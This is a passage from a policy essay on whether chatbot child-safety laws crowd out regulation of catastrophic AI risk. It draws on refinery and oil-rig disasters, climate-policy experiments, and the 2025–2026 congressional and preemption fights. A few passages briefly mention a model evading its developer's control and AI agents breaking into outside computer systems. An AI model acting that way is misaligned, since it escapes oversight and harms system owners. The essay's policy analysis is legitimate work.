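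Showing that the tasks competed would require evidence that injury prevention took time or money from process safety. The nearest evidence comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, which BP formed and funded at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. The panel found that head office had overloaded staff at the company's five US refineries with well-meant initiatives, and that this "may have undermined" process safety. This finding concerned corporate initiatives in general, so it is only weak evidence about injury prevention.

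There is stronger evidence that the low injury rate gave managers false confidence. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. One BP vice president said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Premise 2 requires this kind of inference from one type of safety to another, and the evidence from employment law and hiring audits included no case of it.

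These executives were judging their own refinery, and they had other information. In August 2004, its process safety manager had told plant managers that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of the process-safety losses in BP's refining business that year. The executives seem to have given the reassuring number more weight than the bad news already available, so giving them a second number might not have been enough.

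Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. The consultants' explanation was that an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, but neglected equipment might not fail until someone else had the job.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing an explosion that killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig operated by Transocean. Officials were on the rig that day praising its low injury rate, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

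About six weeks before the disaster, oil and gas flowed up the same well for 33 minutes before workers noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that BP did nothing about the slow response. An injury rate doesn't register a near miss if nobody is hurt. The newspaper also reported that Transocean gave its top managers bonuses for their safety record in the year of the disaster.

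The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) found that both companies had paid more attention to personal safety than to the systems that prevent major accidents. Their written policies for managing major accident risk were stricter than the law required, but the companies did not apply them at the well. The Board had also criticized the safety measures used by US trade associations in an earlier presentation, so the problem was not limited to these two companies.

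One finding bears on the possibility that c is negative. BP and Transocean had run successful personal safety programmes but had not adequately applied the same methods to process safety, even though the two tasks could have shared tools. This matters to supporters of narrow AI rules because a tool built for child safety makes work on catastrophic risk easier only if someone adapts it.

### Budget cuts, selected cases and a neglected rule

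Cost cutting is the main rival explanation for Texas City. The refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. In late 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for another 25 percent budget cut, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it. A refinery this short of money might have neglected its equipment even if nobody had tracked injury rates. The two explanations are compatible, since a good injury rate may have made the cuts easier to defend.

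Another problem is that investigators studied these cases because disaster followed. Many refineries with low injury rates have presumably never had a major explosion, and federal investigators don't write reports about them. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by matching two federal databases. It compared workplace injury and illness rates at 1,086 US facilities that stored hazardous chemicals with the facilities' records of serious chemical accidents from 1996 to 2000.

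After adjusting for the amount and danger of the chemicals on site, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant association between injury rates and major accidents. Without that adjustment, injury rates were 24 percent lower at facilities that had reported at least one accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or major property damage, which resembles crowding out. The kind of facility explains much of this difference. Petrochemical plants, for example, have fewer routine injuries than poultry processors but larger stocks of dangerous chemicals.

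This is good evidence against using injury rates to judge the risk of an explosion, but weaker evidence about whether preventing injuries crowds out preventing major accidents. Facilities with low injury rates should have more major accidents than similar facilities if the two kinds of safety work compete, and fewer if they share tools. Only 53 facilities had an accident of the kind described above, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Well-run companies may also do both kinds of work well, which would hide any competition between the two.

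The focus on injuries also did not prevent the government from adopting a rule against catastrophes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, adopted a process-safety standard in 1992, 13 years before Texas City.

OSHA planned to enforce the standard mainly through comprehensive inspections scheduled in advance. But from 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out only nine of these in the targeted industries, none at an oil refinery. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City.

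The Chemical Safety Board concluded that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates, while important, had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes, so crowding out may have happened inside the regulator as well as the company. OSHA had recognized this danger in 1990, after an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people, and had said it would change how it set priorities. During the 1990s it began to collect injury data from individual sites, which helped it choose where to send inspectors but probably gave injury rates more weight. OSHA also lacked specialists. One official said the country had a single fully trained and experienced process-safety inspection team, with three or four inspectors.

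Britain had a separate staff of 105 inspectors, typically engineers and scientists, for sites with major hazards, and it inspected each of its nine refineries in detail every year. Having separate staff for major hazards at a regulator is the same remedy as having a separate catastrophic-risk team at a company.

California could face OSHA's problem if the Attorney General's office enforces both SB 1119 and SB 53. Complaints from parents may arrive every week, while a developer could break its catastrophic-risk framework without anyone outside the company noticing. SB 243 makes fewer demands on the state's lawyers because injured people enforce it themselves.

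### The sign of c at an AI developer

Crowding out can happen inside a company only if it does both kinds of work. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model has little or no catastrophic-risk research to crowd out. For a frontier developer with a popular chatbot, the sign of c probably depends on the type of catastrophe and how soon the company must comply.

The two tasks seem most likely to share tools for monitoring. To refer suicidal users to a crisis service, a company needs software that can recognize a worrying conversation as it happens. It might also add people to review difficult cases. With different examples and experts, it could adapt that system to detect someone seeking help with a nerve agent. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also serve both purposes. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI worked on the model's responses about both self-harm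 and weapons.

A system for monitoring customers is much less useful against a model that evades its developer's control inside the company, because there may be no customer conversation to monitor. It also doesn't stop someone from stealing the model's weights. For these risks, c may be close to zero, or positive if the same researchers have to work on both.

A company that already handles child-safety emergencies will have incident-response staff who know how to preserve records and contact the authorities at night, as SB 53's shortest reporting deadline may require. Those skills would also help in a catastrophic incident, but one small team can't handle two emergencies at once.

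The two kinds of test need different experts, since a child psychologist can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. But both kinds may need the same engineers and computing power, often in the last weeks before a launch. The forum story about the safety researcher and the face-recognition regulator is set at this stage, when competition for those resources is most plausible.

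Deadlines matter because a company can't quickly hire people with rare skills. SB 243 took effect less than three months after Newsom signed it, so an unprepared company would probably have had to borrow staff from other work. SB 1119 gives companies almost ten months before most of its duties begin. The tasks might therefore compete for staff at first, then share tools once the company has hired more people and built its monitoring system. Lawmakers could reduce this early competition by giving companies more time, but children would then wait longer for protection.

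The best-known dispute over safety resources at an AI company did not involve a narrow harm rule. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. This is one departing employee's account, but it suggests that product launches can compete with catastrophic-risk research for resources more strongly than consumer protection does. A narrow rule that delayed a launch could even give researchers more time.

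A narrow rule can help only so much, because legal requirements gave AI ethics workers leverage on what the law required but very little on anything else. A child-safety law may therefore lead a company to fund tools that catastrophic-risk researchers can use, without making its managers more willing to listen to those researchers.

Together, these points suggest that c is negative for the misuse of public chatbots and near zero for dangers inside the company, with some competition around deadlines. This judgement rests on what the tasks involve, and records of how companies spend staff time could overturn it.

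Neither SB 243 nor SB 53 requires a company to publish those records. The most useful disclosure would be how much staff time and computing power each developer spends on consumer harm and on catastrophic risk every quarter, starting well before a new rule takes effect. Developers could also report the share of their catastrophic-risk tasks they finish on time, the figure that fell at Texas City, and which safety measures affect managers' bonuses. To keep the numbers from competitors, they could put them in the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires them to send to the Office of Emergency Services.

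Researchers could then compare frontier developers that run large consumer chatbots with those that sell mainly to businesses. Suppose catastrophic-risk staff grew by 10 percent at the consumer companies in the year after a chatbot law and by 30 percent at the others. That would be evidence of crowding out even though no team had shrunk, but it would not be conclusive, because there are few frontier developers and they differ in many other ways.

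Companies would also have to classify their staff consistently. An engineer who maintains a system for detecting both suicidal users and would-be poisoners could count towards either total, and a company facing criticism would be tempted to count her towards both. Outside evaluators with access to the company's staff could check the classification by asking her what she had worked on that month.

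## Crowding out in public opinion and legislatures

A narrow harm rule could also weaken outside oversight of catastrophic risk by satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded it. The political scientist Murray Edelman (not Lauren Edelman, who studied employers) explained how this can happen in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that organized groups, such as regulated companies, often follow the details of a regulatory law and win favourable rules or weak enforcement. Most other people learn little more than that the law passed, take it as a sign that the government has dealt with the threat, and stop pressing for action. He called this symbolic reassurance.

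On this account, the people who go quiet are mostly people who never organized. Parents who testify at hearings keep track of what a law does, so their continued campaigning after SB 243 is weak evidence about whether the law reassured everyone else.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised a similar worry in June 2026, just after the House passed the KIDS Act. This package of online child-safety measures would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it left out a duty to design platforms with children's safety in mind, which is central to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Cantwell feared that a weak child-safety law would displace a stronger one. She said senators would not let "bad legislation with a good title" pass and then think that somebody had done something, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's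 Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Her worry, like the campaigner's complaint about Hawaii's chatbot bill, concerned a single kind of harm.

Narrow rules could also crowd out catastrophic-risk rules by taking up time, even if they reassure nobody. A committee can hold only so many hearings and votes in a session, and an advocacy group that spends a year on a chatbot bill has less time for a frontier bill. This competition for time occurs while the narrow bill is moving and largely ends when it passes, which is when symbolic reassurance begins. A shortage of time is therefore the more likely explanation if legislators neglect a frontier bill while working on a chatbot bill, but reassurance becomes more plausible if they neglect it the year after.

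### Small measures and support for a carbon tax

Most experiments on this question concern climate change. In 2017, the political scientist Seth Werfel published a set with more than 14,000 participants in Japan, where many households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked a randomly chosen group to report their energy-saving actions, then asked everyone about a tax increase on carbon emissions. Those who had listed their actions were less likely to support the tax, and the difference was larger among those who had done more. Since listing the actions only reminded people of what they had already done, feeling that enough progress had been made seems to have been enough to lower support.

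A New Zealand study, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), found a similar effect. Its 1,846 participants owned small rural properties, and some first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. The New Zealand research institute Landcare Research reports that this information reduced support for climate policy and was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy.

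In both studies the small measure was something people did at home. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came closer to the question about AI laws in 2019, because they paired a weak government policy with a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 per ton in the first experiments. The weak one was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them, which in this case enrolled households in a renewable energy plan by default. Participants could support either policy, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. These are some of the results:

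| Small policy and participants | Support for the tax alone or asked about first | Support for the tax with the small policy available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Green energy nudge, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Green energy nudge, about 400 people who read that the tax would be painful | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge, about 400 people who read the same about the tax | 44% | 44% |
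| Green energy nudge, 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Green energy nudge, about 380 people | 70% | 60% |
| Green energy nudge with a statement that its total effect is small, about 390 people | 70% | 72% |

The 10-point fall in the fifth row just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, as did an 8-point fall in another experiment. But the effect was clear across all the experiments on climate policy. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

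More than half of the policy school's graduates in the study held or had held a position in which they influenced public policy. Crowding out also appeared in a separate analysis of that group, so policy experience did not prevent it.

### One problem or two

The retirement nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, presumably because people don't think pensions help the climate. Whether a chatbot law resembles the green nudge or the retirement nudge depends on how people classify it. Someone who thinks of "AI safety" as one problem might feel that SB 243 has made a start on it and want SB 53 less, but someone who sees chatbots as a child protection issue and engineered pathogens as a national security issue has no reason to treat one law as a substitute for the other. Nobody seems to have measured which view most voters or legislators take.

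The last row of the table suggests that stating a policy's limits can reduce crowding out. When participants read that the nudge would have little total effect and that most emissions came from other sources, support for the tax recovered, and support for the nudge did not fall significantly. The sponsor of a chatbot bill could likewise say that the bill protects children who use chatbots but does nothing about models that could help someone make a weapon. If people respond to AI laws as they did to climate policies, the bill would lose few votes as a result.

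*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a higher goal. This advice may suit climate policy better than AI, because people already know that saving electricity and taxing carbon serve the same goal. If people currently see chatbot harms and catastrophic risk as separate problems, calling a chatbot law the first step toward safe AI could lead them to see the two as one problem, which is the condition under which crowding out occurred.

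Costs seem to matter too. *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy. It did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. Hagmann and his co-authors similarly think that nudges offer false hope of solving a problem without much cost, and they found that support for the tax recovered when people read that its revenue could reduce other taxes. (Their data don't fit this explanation perfectly, because in one experiment crowding out was no stronger when they described the tax as more painful.)

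Most of the direct cost of a catastrophic-risk rule falls on a few frontier developers, so ordinary voters have little reason to look for a cheaper substitute. Legislators may have more reason, because voting for a strict frontier bill can mean a fight with rich companies, while a popular child-safety bill lets them claim to have acted on AI without one. The climate experiments therefore give more reason to worry about legislators than about the public, although even the experiment with policy graduates measured only opinions on hypothetical choices.

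### When a small request leads to a larger one

Psychologists have also found the opposite effect, which they call the foot in the door. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Among householders who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed. Among those who had already been asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed. Nearly half agreed when the earlier request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, so the effect carried over from one cause to another.

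A common explanation is that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as helpful. Similarly, a senator who votes for a chatbot bill might come to see herself as someone who regulates AI. This would not apply to voters who only hear about the bill, because they haven't done anything. But the later evidence for the effect is weaker than the 1966 experiment suggests. Beaman and co-authors reviewed fifteen years of research in 1983 and found mixed results, including some that showed the opposite effect. These experiments also concerned personal requests, whereas legislators deciding on a second bill also face pressure from lobbyists, deadlines and party leaders.

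The closest experiments on AI test the reverse claim. Some critics say that the debate on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were consistently more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

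This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among its dangers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of narrow rules. Concern about catastrophe started lower and might be easier to displace. Headlines also raise alarm, whereas Murray Edelman's theory is about laws that relieve it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether learning about a narrow AI rule reduces support for a catastrophic-risk rule. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group could read about the narrow rule, and another could also read a sentence explaining what the rule leaves out. The results would be much more useful if participants included state legislators and their staff. Surveying participants again a month later would show whether any effect lasts, a question the climate experiments leave open.

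### Advocates' debate over weak regulation

AI safety advocates disagree about how much effort modest laws deserve. One of them, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, set out the arguments in August 2026. A weak law might shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable, making a strong law easier to pass. Or it might cause regulation fatigue, in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some.

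The advocate did not find the evidence decisive either way. Some weak regulations were followed by strong ones and others were not. Where strong ones did follow, a change in public attitudes could have caused both. The most rigorous relevant research the advocate found was the 1983 review of foot-in-the-door experiments, so both sides are relying largely on intuition.

The advocate's argument about opportunity cost is more useful, because it separates endorsing a bill from campaigning for it. An organization that mainly works for strong measures can endorse SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act in an afternoon, and this crowds out nothing if no stronger bill is competing with them. Months of lobbying, however, would take staff time that could have gone to building support for something stronger. The advocate welcomes weak regulation on balance but tentatively prefers to work on strong regulation.

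The point about competing bills is correct but incomplete. It explains why a legislature can pass a chatbot law and a frontier law in the same session, as California did in 2025, but the absence of a stronger bill may itself result from crowding out. If every group that could have drafted one worked on chatbots that year instead, an observer would see no competing bill and conclude that the chatbot campaign had displaced nothing. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask advocates and legislative staff what they had planned to work on.

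Weak rules are also different from narrow ones. Most of the rules the advocate considered, such as published safety frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities, are weak rules about catastrophic risk. They could reveal a frightening incident before a disaster happens. A narrow rule, such as a self-harm protocol, is unlikely to do that. One of the better arguments for weak regulation therefore doesn't apply to narrow harm rules, but the argument about fatigue still does if people think of AI as one subject.

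### From chatbots to catastrophic risk in Congress, 2026

Congress focused its AI work mostly on narrow harms in the first half of 2026, then turned abruptly to catastrophic risk. This sequence provides a rough natural test of whether attention to narrow harms crowds out attention to catastrophic risk.

Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reported in March that claims in lawsuits that chatbots reinforced delusions or pushed people toward suicide were among the few technology issues to alarm both parties. The AI safety advocate Max Tegmark told Axios that such cases might produce narrower rules than some people wanted but could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".

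That spring, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* described lawmakers as increasingly focused on chatbots' risks to children. In May, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told parents at the Capitol that "if we do nothing else in Washington", Congress needed to protect children (The Washington Times, 2026). The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 on June 29.

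In July, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The break-ins later became one of the main arguments for a catastrophic-risk law, but they did not immediately change the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda. On August 5 the committee approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, a bill on children's privacy with chatbots and a bill on AI toys. All four passed by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, and Cruz's prepared remarks dealt with children's safety and did not mention the break-ins. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group of civil rights organizations criticized the package that day for setting no enforceable federal AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages.

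The turn came in September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings revived existing bipartisan bills, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI. In a letter asking for a vote, they wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage such agents could do.

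The most ambitious talks involved Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes what they were discussing on September 11:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
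- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons.

The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A law with all these features would have gone well beyond SB 53.

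*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. They did not, and by September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that his committee could vote on it only after the November election. At about the same time, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

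### Whether the child-safety bills delayed the Senate talks

The argument that there was a delay is based on timing. The same committee and chairman were responsible for both subjects, and the committee used its August session for children's safety. By the September talks, the House had only one week of work scheduled before the election and the Senate had three, so starting a month earlier could have mattered a great deal.

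But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the Thune–Klobuchar proposal built on a bill the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress. They could have pushed a successor earlier, and a lack of urgency and agreement seems a more likely reason for the delay than chatbots taking up all their time.

The reasons politicians gave for inaction in September also suggest that the child-safety bills were not the cause. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Cantwell opposed a light-touch law and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, likewise attributed the trouble to disagreement over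 how far the bill should go.

None of them argued that Congress had already dealt with AI by protecting children. Trump came closest to an argument from existing law when he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", but he was talking about the government's powers in general, not a chatbot rule. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited a tight timetable and other legislative priorities. That fits the attention mechanism better, but Roll Call's account doesn't link those priorities to child safety. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since a senator whom the August vote had reassured probably wouldn't say so.

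Another bill suggests that lack of time was not the only obstacle in the Senate. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that by October 1 a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed. The Senate could still pass bills that autumn if nobody objected to them.

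The child-safety bills may also have helped oversight of catastrophic risk. Blumenthal sponsored both KOSA and the bill to assess advanced AI, so for at least one senator, interest in children's safety did not displace interest in catastrophe. KOSA would impose a duty of care on online platforms. The AI negotiators used the same phrase a month after the committee approved KOSA, and may have borrowed it. But a duty of care is a basic idea in negligence law that any senator's lawyer would know, and the House had just dropped KOSA's version from its own package, so the phrase was not an obvious way to win votes.

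Tegmark's prediction about the taboo came partly true, since members of both parties were asking for rules for frontier AI by September. The break-ins and the employees' warnings are enough to explain this without the chatbot cases. Solender points out that the two parties now cooperate on major laws most often in response to crises.

The child-safety bills therefore probably had little effect on the September talks. Five weeks after approving them, leading members of the committee were discussing a much stronger law on a different AI risk, so they had apparently not tired of AI legislation. An earlier start might have produced a bill in time for a committee vote, but it would not have removed the opposition of Trump and Johnson or the dispute over preemption, which some politicians have tried to trade for child-safety laws.

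This test provides almost no evidence about symbolic reassurance, because none of the child-safety bills had become law when the talks began. A large shock may also overwhelm a crowding-out effect that would matter in quieter times. In the spring, before the break-ins, bills on catastrophic risk waited while child-safety bills advanced. Crowding out would explain this, but so would the lack of any organized group pushing for frontier rules as hard as bereaved parents pushed for KOSA. The committee's internal records could help distinguish the two explanations if they show that someone asked for time on a frontier bill and the time went to a chatbot bill instead.

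## Legal displacement: preemption and the trade for child-safety laws

A narrow law can weaken oversight of catastrophic risk even when everyone understands how little it covers. Congress can add a clause that overrides state laws, or legislators can pass the narrow law in exchange for votes to override state laws on another subject. Either way, the state laws stop applying regardless of what judges or voters believe about the companies, so this part of premise 3 does not depend on premise 2.

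Preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. If Congress set a national deadline of 15 days as a floor, developers would still have to report within 72 hours in New York. If the deadline were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its shorter one. Congress sometimes says which state laws it is overriding, and courts sometimes infer that a state law is overridden, for instance when a company could not obey both the state and federal laws.

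Legislators can trade support for laws on unrelated subjects. A senator who cares about deepfakes can agree to override state laws on pathogen risk in return for a deepfake law, knowing that the deepfake law does nothing about pathogens.

### Cigarette labels, 1965 to 1992

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded with a rule that would have required packets and advertisements to carry a warning that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also began to act.

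Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in 1965. From January 1966, every packet had to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". In return, no state or federal agency could require any other health statement on the packet, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. One of the act's declared purposes was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. The journalist Elizabeth Drew called the act a quiet victory for the cigarette lobby in The Atlantic in 1965.

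The restriction on advertising rules expired in mid-1969, which forced Congress to return to the subject. By then the Federal Communications Commission had proposed banning cigarette advertising on radio and television, and California's Senate had voted to ban it in print as well. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 strengthened the warning label and banned broadcast advertising from January 1971. The 1965 act had stopped states from requiring a "statement", but the new act more broadly stopped them from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of labelled cigarettes.

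It took more than two decades for the Supreme Court to settle what those words did to lawsuits. Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942, died of lung cancer in 1984, and a jury awarded her husband $400,000. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), seven justices agreed that the 1965 act had blocked rules by legislatures and agencies but not claims for damages. They split over the 1969 act, and the opinion that controlled the outcome had the support of only four. It sorted the claims as follows:

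- **Blocked:** claims that advertising after 1969 should have included more or clearer warnings, and claims that advertising had neutralized the official warning.
- **Allowed:** claims that a company broke an express promise, lied about a material fact, conspired to mislead people, or was negligent in testing its cigarettes.

States also kept their power to tax cigarettes, restrict sales to minors and ban smoking in public buildings. In the 1990s, state attorneys general sued the industry on other legal grounds, and most settled in 1998 for more than $200 billion and new limits on marketing. The ceiling therefore delayed and redirected tobacco control but did not end it.

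The cigarette label displaced other rules whether or not anyone believed it made cigarettes safe. A judge who thought the warning useless would still have had to dismiss a claim that it should have been stronger. But the label and the rules it displaced dealt with the same harm, so the closest AI parallel would be a weak federal chatbot law that overrode stricter state chatbot laws. Using a child-safety law to displace a frontier AI law would go further, because the two address different harms, and the cigarette acts are not a precedent for that.

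### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly barred states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while allowing laws that promote AI. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. The moratorium's wording was wide enough to cover California's SB 243 and SB 53, which had not yet been enacted.

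Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long campaigned for online child safety, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of people, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. A day later she withdrew her support, saying Congress could not block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

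The vote margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the deal collapsed. Child safety was also one of several objections. State attorneys general defended their own powers, and musicians defended a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Still, Zweifel-Keegan calls Blackburn the primary blocker in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, and children were the first group she named when explaining her decision.

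The moratorium's defeat is the best evidence that concern about narrow harms has protected catastrophic-risk rules. If it had passed, California would have had to choose between enforcing SB 53 and keeping some of its broadband money. But few chatbot laws existed at the time, so most of the protection came from politicians who wanted states to be free to pass child-safety laws.

Blackburn's statement also pointed to a possible trade. If states had to keep their powers only until Congress passed KOSA, a White House that wanted preemption knew it could offer KOSA in return.

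### An order that spared child-safety laws

Supporters of preemption next tried to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill. In a letter of November 26, 2025, members of Congress opposed this and a planned executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress left the moratorium out of the bill, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

A president can't override state laws by order alone, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, and called for officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but the listed exemptions did not include frontier-safety laws.

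The child-safety exemption covered only the proposed legislation, so the task force could in principle still sue over a chatbot law. Even so, the exemption gave parents campaigning for chatbot laws less reason to resist preemption. They had stood to lose under the 2025 moratorium, as had researchers campaigning for SB 53, but only the researchers stood to lose under the order's proposal.

The administration could also stop a frontier bill without a preemption law. A 2026 frontier bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the Utah Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator, so the bill does not seem to have hurt him with Republican voters.

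### What each proposal would do to state laws

By December 2026 Congress had not enacted any general preemption of state AI laws. The main proposals would treat the two kinds of state law very differently:

| Proposal | State frontier-safety laws | State child-safety laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked; the compromise exempted some | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
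| Executive order, December 2025 | Not exempt from the law it asked for | Exempt from that law | Signed, but cannot override state law by itself |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Replaced by federal duties for three years | Mostly preserved | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
| Blackburn package, June 2026 | Unknown, as no text is public | Some preserved | Not enacted |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Not its subject | Disputed during drafting | Passed the House; no enactment reported |
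| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports | Preserved | Under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | More protective laws preserved | No loss announced | Summary published, full text not yet released |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Stronger laws preserved | Stronger laws preserved | Outline only |

The first detailed text came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI products.

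The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", and two other California laws, on training data and on watermarks for AI-generated media, as laws that it would preempt. For the states, the difference between federalizing and preempting is smaller than it sounds. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft's preemption clause to affect the three frontier laws most, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that it could preempt them. The federal duties would have closely resembled the state ones, and state attorneys general could have enforced them, but states could not have made them stricter.

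Most chatbot laws would have survived, because they govern a product that companies offer to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law requiring changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release would have been harder to classify. SB 243's notices and crisis referrals look safe, but SB 1119 is less clearly safe because it requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot.

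The sponsors' allies made the draft's protection of child-safety laws part of their case for overriding frontier laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin praised the draft for setting one national standard for model development while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children".

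### Blackburn's negotiations and the KIDS Act

Days after that draft appeared, the White House was negotiating a different bargain with Blackburn. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that the White House would support several measures members of Congress wanted, in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson named the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

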